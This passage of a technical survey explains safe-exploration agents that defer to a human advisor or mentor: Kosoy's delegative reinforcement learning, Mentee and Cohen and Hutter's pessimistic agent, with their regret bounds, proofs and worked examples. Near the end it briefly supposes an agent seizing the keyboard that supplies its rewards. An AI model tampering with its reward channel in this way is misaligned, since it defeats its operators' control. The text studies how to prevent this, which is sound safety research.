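Kosoy's 2019 paper gives an explicit algorithm. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each with probability $1/N$. Each hypothesis pairs a possible environment with a possible advisor policy that is $\epsilon$-sane for that environment. The agent sees the current state and knows the reward for each state.

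The algorithm is based on posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. Every $T$ steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows an optimal policy for that hypothesis until the next draw. It explores by occasionally acting on hypotheses that it considers unlikely.

Exploration can cause irreversible harm where there are traps, so Kosoy adds a check before each action. The agent acts only if, under every hypothesis it is still considering, the advisor would take that action in the current state with probability above zero. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

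The check relies on the advisor's sanity, which implies that any action the advisor might take under a given hypothesis is safe under that hypothesis. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, that action is therefore safe in the true environment, as long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis.

After each step, the agent updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, because a single improbable hypothesis could otherwise make it keep delegating. If it deletes the hypothesis it is following, then until the next draw it takes any action that passes the check, or delegates if no action does.

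For example, suppose a car makes the same trip repeatedly and can cross an old bridge or take a longer road. Under the "sound" hypothesis, the bridge is safe and the advisor crosses it on one trip in ten. Under the "unsound" hypothesis, the bridge would collapse and the advisor never crosses it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and $\eta$ is 5%. When the agent draws "unsound", it takes the longer road, which passes the check. When it draws "sound", it proposes to cross the bridge, but it delegates because the advisor would never cross if the bridge were unsound.

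If the advisor crosses, the probability that the bridge is unsound drops to zero. The agent can then cross on every trip, although the advisor crosses on only one in ten. If the advisor takes the long road, the probability that the bridge is sound falls from 50% to 47.4%. After 28 such choices, that probability is below 5%, so the agent deletes the hypothesis that the bridge is sound and stops asking. If the bridge is sound, there is a 5% chance that the agent will make this mistake and take the long road forever.

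In the comments on Cohen's post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), a reader asked whether the agent takes an action only after seeing the advisor take it in the same state. Kosoy answered that the agent can generalize, because each observation changes the probabilities of whole hypotheses. Seeing the advisor cross one bridge, for example, might show that similar bridges are safe. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses instead of the number of states.

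### The regret bound

Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, the agent's regret is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)T\ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)T\ln N}{\eta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The quantity $\bar t$ measures roughly how many steps' worth of reward a non-fatal mistake costs, averaged over the hypotheses. Kosoy relates it to the mixing time of the optimal policy, which is the time the policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern of states.

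The term $\eta N$ accounts for the risk that the agent deletes the true hypothesis. Each deletion has a chance of at most $\eta$ of removing it, and the agent makes at most $N-1$ deletions. As long as the true hypothesis remains, neither the agent nor the advisor enters a trap, so Kosoy can add up the losses interval by interval. The agent may end an interval in a poor but recoverable position, and so loses about $\bar t$ steps of reward in every $T$, which gives the second term.

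The other two terms come from a limit on how much the agent can learn. Its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is $\ln N$, so it cannot expect to gain more information than that. When the agent wants to take an action but the check fails, hypotheses with a total probability of at least $\eta$ imply that the advisor takes this action more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, while others with a total probability of at least $\eta$ imply that the advisor never does. Each such delegation therefore provides information of order at least $\eta\epsilon$ on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. With exact constants, this limit is about 365 for the old bridge, where the agent actually delegates at most 28 times.

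The last term in the bound accounts for the intervals in which the agent delegates, and the square-root term accounts for the reward lost by following a wrong hypothesis. When this loss is large, the rewards also provide evidence that the hypothesis is wrong, because the expected information from an interval is at least $2\eta$ times the square of the expected loss.

Lowering $\eta$ makes the agent less likely to delete the truth but increases the number of requests. A longer interval $T$ reduces the cost of changing plans but makes the agent follow wrong hypotheses for longer. Kosoy balances these effects by letting $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a sufficiently long horizon, the regret under each hypothesis is then at most

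$$C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

for some constant $C$. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so a horizon 16 times as long halves the regret bound and only doubles the number of requests.

The bound behaves well asymptotically, but it may become useful only at very long horizons. Regret here is between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. With ten hypotheses, five actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 9$, and assuming $C = 1$, the bound falls below 1 only when $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter, exceeds 345 million. With a thousand hypotheses, that threshold rises to $10^{21}$. Much of the increase in horizon comes from requiring a guarantee for each hypothesis separately. If an average over the hypotheses is enough, the thresholds are about 35,000 steps for ten hypotheses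 and a billion for a thousand.

### What the agent needs from its designer and its advisor

The theorem assumes realizability for both the environment and the advisor, meaning that the list of hypotheses must contain the true environment paired with the true advisor. The advisor's policy may depend only on the current state, so if the advisor is a driver who behaves differently when tired, the state must include tiredness. The list must also be finite. For infinite lists, the 2017 post still proves that the agent approaches optimal performance, but gives no rate of convergence.

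The designer must also know how far ahead the agent should plan, because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on $\gamma$. The algorithm is therefore not "anytime", meaning that the theorem does not describe a single agent whose performance keeps improving the longer it runs.

The comparison with the optimal policy requires that, in every state, the advisor sometimes acts optimally. The cautious driver who never overtakes the lorry fails this condition whenever overtaking is best. An agent that knew the driver's value could still overtake, but Kosoy's agent would never see evidence that overtaking is safe. In the comments on Cohen's post, Kosoy suggested assuming instead that the advisor sometimes takes a "good enough" action. The agent would then be compared with the best policy made up of such actions. This assumption is more plausible for humans, and the agent could still outperform the advisor by choosing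 well among the actions the advisor sometimes takes.

The 2019 theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, and breaking this assumption even once can do more harm than the slip itself. Suppose the advisor accidentally runs a red light and nothing happens. The agent then assigns a probability of zero to every hypothesis in which running the light could cause a permanent loss, because a sane advisor would never have run it under those hypotheses. If any hypotheses remain, they all imply that running the light is safe, so the agent may start doing it regularly.

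Cohen argued in the post that proving an agent safe for its entire lifetime, and not just in the limit, seems very difficult. Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically". This is true in the sense that the theorem bounds the total loss over a run with a given horizon, starting from the first step. However, the bound can be loose. In the example with ten hypotheses, if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 million, Kosoy's formula for $\eta$ gives 1.4% (again ignoring constants). Averaged over the hypotheses, the agent's chance of deleting the true one could then be as high as 12%, and once it has done so, the check no longer protects it. Reducing this bound to 1.2% would require a horizon 10,000 times as long.

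In the same comments, Kosoy hoped to extend the theorem beyond finite sets of states by assuming that, catastrophes aside, the advisor never strays so far from the optimal course that returning would take too long. Another commenter replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately, with a correspondingly approximate guarantee.

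That may describe a person's actions well enough, but the agent can repeat an action far more often than its advisor does. Suppose an action permanently destroys 0.01% of the remaining value each time, and all the agent's hypotheses treat it as harmless. A person who takes the action ten times loses 0.1%, while an agent that takes it 10,000 times loses 63%. Earlier in the discussion, Kosoy had proposed limiting this kind of damage by restricting how far the agent's overall behaviour can depart from the advisor's. If the advisor loses long-term value only very slowly, an agent that stays close enough to the advisor's policy must also lose it slowly.

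## Mentee: asking in proportion to what the agent expects to learn (2020)

Kosoy's agent needs a short list of hypotheses and a finite number of states. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter wanted an agent for environments where the same situation may never occur twice. They first showed that, in such environments, an agent that is certain to learn to act optimally will almost always destroy or cripple itself while learning. Their agent, Mentee, therefore aims only to do as well as its mentor.

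### Why learning to act optimally is dangerous

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a given class. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). In the strong version, the gap

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

between the best policy and the agent's goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over all steps so far has to do so. An agent that tries an inferior action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal, because the gap reopens each time. Both versions start from the agent's current history and so forgive earlier mistakes, which makes them easier to satisfy than sublinear regret.

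Cohen and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a computer program could simulate. They assume that in the true environment the agent's value stays clearly below the maximum of 1 in the long run. They call this the No Heaven assumption, since an agent that received nearly maximal rewards forever could safely stop exploring. Under this assumption, they prove that if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of every finite length from that situation infinitely often.

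To see why, suppose an agent drives a car across bridges forever and never steers over the edge. In a second, otherwise identical environment, steering over the edge brings a reward of 1 at every later step. A program for the real environment needs only a few extra lines to simulate this one, so it belongs to the class too. The agent has the same experiences in both environments because it never steers over the edge, the only action that would distinguish them. In the second environment, it misses a value of 1 at every bridge, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes and it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that stops after three attempts fails in the same way in an environment where the fourth attempt brings the reward. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to longer plans by induction on their length.

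Suppose some plan, started from a recurring situation, destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The agent will carry out this plan again and again, and its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this falls below 1% after 459 attempts. The agent therefore destroys itself with probability 1, unless it permanently loses every recognizable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an agent with much power over the world can normally use it to harm itself. They make an exception for a chess program, which never had such power. They prove the same result for weakly optimal agents when the situation recurs on a positive share of all steps.

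The theorem is this harsh because it requires the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including those in which driving off a bridge leads to paradise. Designers could exclude such environments from the class so that their agent would not have to test driving off bridges, but they would need to know in advance which possibilities to exclude. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

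Hutter's AIXI, an agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, avoids this by not being asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives any. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying action 1 at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts giving a reward at step 101, the agent gets only half the possible reward from then on.

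Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, because continuing can be dangerous. But the agent may stop too early or too late. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. A mentor who already knows some of the dangers can explore in the agent's place.

### The probability of deferring

Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, and its beliefs about the mentor's policy only after steps when the mentor acted. When it acts on its own, it follows the policy with the highest value under its mixture $\xi$.

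To decide whether to defer, Mentee considers rollouts, which are runs of consecutive steps under the mentor's control. Let $w_t(\nu,\pi)$ be the probability it assigns before step $t$ to environment $\nu$ together with mentor policy $\pi$. The information gain from a rollout of $m$ steps is

$$\sum_{\nu,\pi} w_{t+m}(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w_{t+m}(\nu,\pi)}{w_t(\nu,\pi)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, and it is zero if the rollout changes nothing. The expected information gain $G_m(t)$ is its average over everything that might happen during the rollout, weighted by Mentee's current beliefs. Mentee then defers at step $t$ with probability

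$$\beta_t = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t-1)} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(t-k)\right\}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of a possible rollout, $k$ is the number of steps since it would have started, and $\eta$ is a constant the designer chooses. Rollouts of length $m$ contribute at most $1/(m(m+1))$ in total. These limits (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1.

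For example, suppose a car starts its first journey at a junction, with $\eta = 1$. It assigns equal probability to the road on the left being a shortcut or a dead end, and it knows that the mentor will turn left. One step with the mentor would show which it is, providing 1 bit of information, and longer rollouts would add nothing. The formula gives a 56% probability of deferring. If the car is already 99% sure that the road is a shortcut, the expected gain is 0.08 bits and the probability of deferring is 4.5%. If the two possibilities are equally likely but the car knows that the mentor has only a 10% chance of turning left, and it will not return to the junction, the probability is 5.6%.

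The formula adapts the exploration rule of an earlier agent, Inq. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Inq explores by itself, choosing whichever actions it expects to be most informative, whereas Mentee can learn only what the mentor's behaviour would reveal.

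Mentee has to consider rollouts of every length because some knowledge takes many steps to acquire. If the mentor knows a route that requires five unusual turns, a car that takes back control after each turn may never learn where the route leads. To estimate the mentor's value more accurately, Mentee also has to predict the results of the mentor's driving over a longer period.

The terms with $k > 0$ are needed because Mentee decides afresh at every step whether to defer. If only new rollouts counted, the probability of deferring might drop to zero partway through a long rollout, and Mentee could never complete it. Counting rollouts that would have started earlier keeps the probability positive until the end, but it also causes some unnecessary deferral. In the first version of the junction example, the car still defers with probability 5.7% at the next step, although it has nothing left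 to learn.

A simpler schedule, such as deferring at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, would not be enough, even though the agent would defer infinitely often. Suppose part of the environment can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of deferrals at those steps is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, so the agent could easily miss all of them. A probability that fell more slowly would catch these steps but could miss even rarer ones. Mentee's probability of deferring depends on what the agent expects to learn, so the probability can rise again after a long period in which the agent rarely defers.

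### What Mentee achieves in the limit

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee's policy $\pi^M$ and the mentor's policy $\pi^h$. With probability 1, the probability of deferring $\beta_t$ goes to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0.$$

For any margin, however small, Mentee's value eventually falls short of the mentor's by no more than that margin, and it may be higher. Unlike Kosoy's advisor, the mentor need never act optimally, because the guarantee compares Mentee only with the mentor.

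The theorem requires Mentee to give positive prior probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. Both priors must also have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount to learn. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues give the prior over environments finite entropy by making its weights fall slightly faster than $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as descriptions get longer.

The effective horizon must also stay bounded as the agent ages. Discounting by a fixed $\gamma$ satisfies this condition. If the reward at step $t$ had weight $1/t^2$, an agent of age $t$ would have to look about $99t$ steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight. Its predictions of the next thousand steps could become perfect while its horizon grew faster than the range it could predict accurately.

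The information Mentee can expect to gain in total is at most the entropy of its prior, which is finite. Let $\rho_t$ be the term in $\beta_t$ for a new rollout of length $m$. The same term appears at each of the following $m-1$ steps, so Mentee completes the rollout with probability at least $\rho_t^m$. If $\rho_t$ exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, Mentee's expected information gain would be infinite, which contradicts the bound. Hence $\rho_t$ goes to zero for every $m$, and so does $\beta_t$.

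Once a rollout has almost nothing to teach Mentee, it must already predict the results of the mentor's actions accurately. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy $\pi^*$, because it keeps observing them. With a bounded horizon, accurate predictions give accurate values, so in the limit

$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*}_\xi \ge V^{\pi^h}_\xi \approx V^{\pi^h}_\mu.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*$ has the highest value under $\xi$. Mentee almost always follows $\pi^*$ by then, so its own value satisfies the same inequality.

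Neither theorem gives a rate. The proof does limit how often a rollout of a given length can remain worthwhile, through the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t^{m+1}\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{m^2(m+1)\,w(\mu,\pi^h)},$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior. But this limit is far too large to be useful. Take 1,000 equally likely pairs of environment and mentor policy, with $\eta = 1$ and rollouts of ten steps. The bound then allows $\rho_t$ to be at least half its maximum on about $5 \times 10^{37}$ steps. Mentee may learn much faster than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

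### The grid-world experiment

*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes how the three tested an approximate version of Mentee. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and the nearest one is at least five moves from the start. A trap gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. Each cell has a 20% chance of containing a trap and the same chance of containing a dispenser.

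The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. At first, Mentee considers each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It assumes that in each cell the mentor chooses at random from some set of directions, which gives $15^{100}$ possible mentor policies. This many policies are manageable because Mentee can update its beliefs about each cell separately.

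Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents: Inq, the Thompson-sampling agent of Leike and colleagues, and BayesExp, which explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough. These three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). It outperformed its mentor because it could return to dispensers that the mentor only wandered past. However, its probability of deferring fell slowly, and it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

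The comparison favours Mentee because none of the other agents had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. The experiment did not test a simpler deferral rule with the same mentor, so it cannot show how much the information-gain formula contributes. The agents also planned only six steps ahead, although their discount factor of 0.99 puts 94% of the weight on rewards after that.

### When Mentee acts alone

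Plaut and colleagues count Mentee's theorem among the guarantees that an agent can satisfy despite its earlier errors. If Mentee drives into a river, the inequality still holds, because the mentor could do no better from there.

This can happen at the first step. No rollout can have started earlier, so only the terms with $k = 0$ count, and $\beta_1$ is at most $\pi^2/6 - 1$ (about 64%, with $\pi = 3.14159\ldots$), however large the designer makes $\eta$. In Kosoy's pair of two-state environments, Mentee therefore makes the first move alone at least 35% of the time, and that move is fatal in one of the two environments.

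Mentee also learns little from what its mentor avoids. Its prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it doesn't count a mentor's refusal to cross an old bridge as evidence that the bridge is weak. Mentee learns nothing about the bridge by deferring to a mentor who never crosses, and once it knows the mentor's habits it has no reason to ask. Suppose it believes that the bridge is sound with probability 90%, that crossing has value 1 if so and 0 otherwise, and that the long way round has value 0.8. Mentee then crosses, because crossing has an expected value of 0.9.

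Mentee may also explore without asking the mentor, because its own policy maximizes expected reward just as a Bayesian agent's does. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a Bayesian agent with a broad enough prior will seek information whenever it expects this to improve its later rewards. In the example with two actions, the Bayesian agent therefore has to try action 1 early in its life, since never trying it is worth less.

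An alternative is to let a human watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the human can recognize the danger in time. They argue, however, that a mentor may be unable to recognize some disastrous sequences of actions and avoid them only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. Deferring protects Mentee from such sequences while the mentor is in control, but when Mentee acts alone, it may find one and expect a high reward from it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalization could lead Mentee to destroy itself while exploiting what it has learned. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, addresses this risk by judging its plans according to bad outcomes it cannot yet rule out.

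## The pessimistic agent: asking when the mentor might do better than the worst case (2020)

Mentee crosses the old bridge because a 10% risk of collapse barely lowers the average value of crossing. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's paper instead judges each plan by its worst outcome under any model of the world that the agent still considers plausible, and follows the plan whose worst outcome is best.

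### Choosing the best worst case

Like Mentee, the agent keeps a weighted list of possible environments, or world-models. It ranks them by current weight and adds them to a set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, most probable first, until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Its plan is then

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

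where $\pi$ ranges over all deterministic policies. The agent takes the first action of this plan and recalculates at the next step.

For example, suppose a car must choose a route after a storm. It has three world-models, for mild, moderate and severe damage to the roads, which give the routes these values:

| Route | Mild (70%) | Moderate (25%) | Severe (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain pass | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
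| Valley road | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Motorway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the set contains only the "mild" model, so the car takes the mountain pass. With $\beta = 0.9$, the set also contains "moderate". The worst values are now 0.4 for the pass, 0.6 for the valley road and 0.5 for the motorway, so the car takes the valley road. With $\beta = 0.99$, the set contains all three models and the car takes the motorway. An ordinary Bayesian agent would take the pass, which has the highest average value (0.73).

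At the old bridge, an agent with $\beta$ of 0.9 or more also considers the model in which the bridge collapses. The worst-case value of crossing is then 0, so the agent goes the long way round.

Cohen and Hutter adapted this design from an optimistic agent that maximizes the best case to explore more. Pessimism makes the agent explore less, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible.

### When the agent defers

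At each step, the agent draws one world-model $\hat\nu$ and one model of the mentor's policy $\hat\pi$ at random, according to its current beliefs. This is the posterior sampling that Kosoy's agent uses to choose its plans. It then compares two values:

$$X_t = V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat\nu}(h_{<t}), \qquad Y_t = \max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

$X_t$ is what the mentor would achieve if the sampled models were right, and $Y_t$ is the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan. The agent also draws a positive random number $Z_t$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers for one step if

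$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad\text{or}\quad Y_t = 0.$$

Suppose the car knows that its mentor always takes the valley road. With $\beta = 0.99$, the car's own plan is worth 0.5 in the worst case. The car draws the "mild" model with probability 70%. The mentor's advantage is then 0.2, and $Z_t$ is smaller than this with probability 10%. The car draws the "moderate" model with probability 25%. The advantage is then 0.1, and $Z_t$ is smaller with probability 5%. In the "severe" model the mentor does worse than the motorway, so the car does not defer. Overall, the car defers with probability 8.25%. With $\beta = 0.9$ this falls to 3.5%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the car never defers, because it expects 0.9 from the pass.

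Drawing models at random keeps the agent from dismissing a mentor who might know something valuable. Suppose the mentor's route has a 5% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0.3. Its average value is 0.335, so a car that compared averages would always take the motorway, which is worth 0.5. With random draws, the car defers 1.25% of the time and eventually finds out what the mentor's route is worth.

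The noise $Z_t$ must sometimes be arbitrarily close to zero, so that even a small advantage for the mentor leads to some deferral. It must also sometimes exceed 1, the largest possible value of $X_t$, so that the agent keeps acting for itself part of the time and learns what its own plans lead to. Because $Z_t$ is always positive, the probability of deferring goes to zero as the mentor's advantage does.

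The condition $Y_t = 0$ covers situations in which every plan might be disastrous, such as Kosoy's pair of two-state environments. If the two environments have equal weights and $\beta$ is at least 0.5, the agent considers both. Each first move is fatal in one of them, so every plan has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent defers.

This works only because the agent considers only deterministic plans. If it could toss a coin for its first move, it would survive half the time in either environment, so its worst-case value would be 0.5 and it might well act alone. Cohen and Hutter justify the restriction on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal. That is true in any single environment, but not always for the worst case over several.

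### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the two results for Mentee also hold for this agent, for every $\beta$ below 1. With probability 1, the value of its policy comes to at least match the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. As with Mentee, the true environment and the mentor's true policy must both have positive prior weight. Every reward the agent actually receives must also be at least some fixed $\varepsilon_r > 0$, so that its worst-case value cannot keep returning to zero. The designers can arrange this by never giving a reward of exactly zero. If they forget, only the performance results fail.

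The proof starts from a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. Two models merge if their probabilities for everything that might happen from now on become the same. As data accumulate, each model on the list either merges with the truth or its weight goes to zero. The limits of the weights add up to 1, so no weight keeps shifting further down the list. After some time, the set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ therefore contains only models from a fixed finite group, all of which are merging with the truth.

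As with any Bayesian learner, merging applies only to the future that the agent's actual behaviour produces, including the results of its own plan.

Suppose that the mentor's policy remained better than the agent's by a fixed margin at infinitely many steps. At each of these steps the agent would have some minimum probability $c$ of deferring. It would then defer for $k$ steps in a row with probability at least about $c^k$, and so would do this infinitely often. Eventually all its top models would predict the first $k$ steps of the mentor's plan correctly. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, the agent would already have copied them, since it chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value. The advantage must therefore come more than $k$ steps ahead, where discounting limits it to $\gamma^k$. This holds for every $k$, so the margin cannot be positive.

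Once the mentor has no advantage in any pair of models that keeps its weight, $X_t$ can rarely exceed $Y_t + Z_t$, and the agent's rate of deferral falls toward zero.

The result gives no rate of convergence, and a useful one would be hard to extract from the proof. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 0.05, the proof requires runs of 29 deferrals in a row. Even if the agent always draws the right pair of models, an advantage of 0.05 makes it defer only 2.5% of the time, so it would complete such a run less than once in $10^{46}$ attempts. In practice it would also learn from shorter runs. Cohen and Hutter say they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction errors.

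### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is the guarantee about unprecedented events. Formally, an event $E$ is any set of histories ending in an action, such as all histories in which the car has just driven onto a pavement. The designers need to know only roughly how much computation it takes to recognize $E$, but they must choose a list of world-models that includes every model computable within a suitable limit. For example, if the list includes all models that run in polynomial time, the result covers every event that a program could recognize in polynomial time.

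For each such event, the list contains a model $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The theorem, Probably Respecting Precedent, states that with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Cohen and Hutter write $w(\mu_E)$ as $c_E\,w(\mu)$, where $c_E$ is the ratio of the two prior weights.

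The proof uses the fact that $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights, which stays at $c_E$. If the current weight of $\mu_E$ is more than $1-\beta$, the set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ must include it, because the models left out have a total weight of less than $1-\beta$. Any plan that causes $E$ immediately therefore has a worst value of 0. If the agent has a plan with a positive worst value, it prefers that plan. Otherwise, it defers.

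It remains to show that $\mu_E$ keeps enough weight, which it does as long as the true model does. Bad luck can lower the true model's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. This follows from Doob's martingale inequality. Intuitively, nobody can expect to profit from betting on a fair game. Setting $1/c$ to the fraction at which $\mu_E$ would drop out gives the bound.

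The protection ends once the mentor has caused $E$, because a single positive reward then refutes $\mu_E$.

One corollary is that, with enough pessimism, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that such actions are simple enough to recognize. This gives no protection if the mentor has even a tiny chance of taking every possible action, as a person who makes mistakes might. A second corollary is that causing a suitably simple unprecedented event is probably never useful to the agent, by its own worst-case estimate.

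The theorem applies to the action that completes an event. Suppose the car brakes too late on ice and slides towards a wall. Just before the crash, every action leads to a collision, so every plan has a worst value of 0 and the car hands control to the mentor. The mentor is then driving when the car hits the wall, which is consistent with the theorem. The model $\mu_E$ makes braking late look worse, because no reward follows the crash, but the theorem does not rule out braking late.

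In a post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen pointed out that "taking an action that will eventually cause $E$ with probability at least $p$" is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it directly. But recognizing this event requires predicting the environment, which may take much more computation than recognizing a crash.

An example in the paper shows a similar effect. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, however high $\beta$ is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who suspects a suitable small bias towards heads will therefore become 99% certain of it, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. Since this event is easy to recognize, the safety theorem also applies. For a very pessimistic agent, both results can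 hold only if the agent's choices build up the evidence but the choice that convinces the observer is most likely the mentor's.

### How much pessimism is needed

To keep the risk of causing $E$ below 1%, the designer has to set $1-\beta$ to a hundredth of $w(\mu_E)$. Suppose prior weights halve with each extra bit of description, the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, and $E$ takes another 100. Then $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-333}$.

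Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could control the first $N$ steps, after which the true environment might have a large weight. This removes the 1,000 bits but not the 100, because the record contains no evidence about an event that hasn't happened. If the true environment has a weight of one half after those steps, $1-\beta$ must still be about $4\times10^{-33}$.

Such an agent avoids harmless new events as well as dangerous ones. Driving on a newly opened road may be just as easy to describe as driving on a pavement, and the agent will leave both to the mentor the first time. It can still outperform the mentor by recombining things it has seen the mentor do, but only if the combination is not itself a simple new event.

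Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to outperform human mentors anyway. They say, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. This supports their expectation for an agent with $\beta = 0.99$. But the safety theorem requires a far higher $\beta$, at which the agent can rely only on patterns that are almost perfectly certain, and people probably miss far fewer of those. Cohen wrote in his post that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident in its safety. Commenting there, Rohin Shah doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

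Avoiding some dangers may take less pessimism than the theorem requires. Suppose an agent has two explanations for its rewards: they reflect how satisfied its operators are, or they are whatever someone types on a certain keyboard. If the second is true, the agent gets the highest reward by seizing the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by trying this to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both explanations seriously gives the plan no more value than it has under the first explanation, where its value is low because the operators would object. Cohen thinks a much lower $\beta$ would be enough here, although he and Hutter present the argument as informal.

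### Computing the plan

Cohen and Hutter provide an algorithm but don't claim that anyone could run it for a powerful agent. The algorithm considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its planning horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an accuracy of 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and three possible rewards, there are $12^{299}$ sequences, or more than $10^{322}$.

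The algorithm is also more pessimistic than the agent in the theorems, because it picks the worst model separately at each future step. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 0.2 and then 0.8, while another predicts 0.8 and then 0.2. Ignoring discounting, both models predict a total of 1, but the algorithm plans for 0.2 at each step, a total of 0.4.

Cohen suggested in his post that a practical version could train an adversary to search for simple models that fit the past but make the agent's plan look bad. He also warned that approximations might lose the safety guarantee. In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) developed a faster way to estimate uncertainty with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method, because pessimistic agents depend on good estimates of what they don't know. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent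 maximizes expected reward under a single mixture of models instead of taking the minimum over them.

### An imitator that defers when its models disagree

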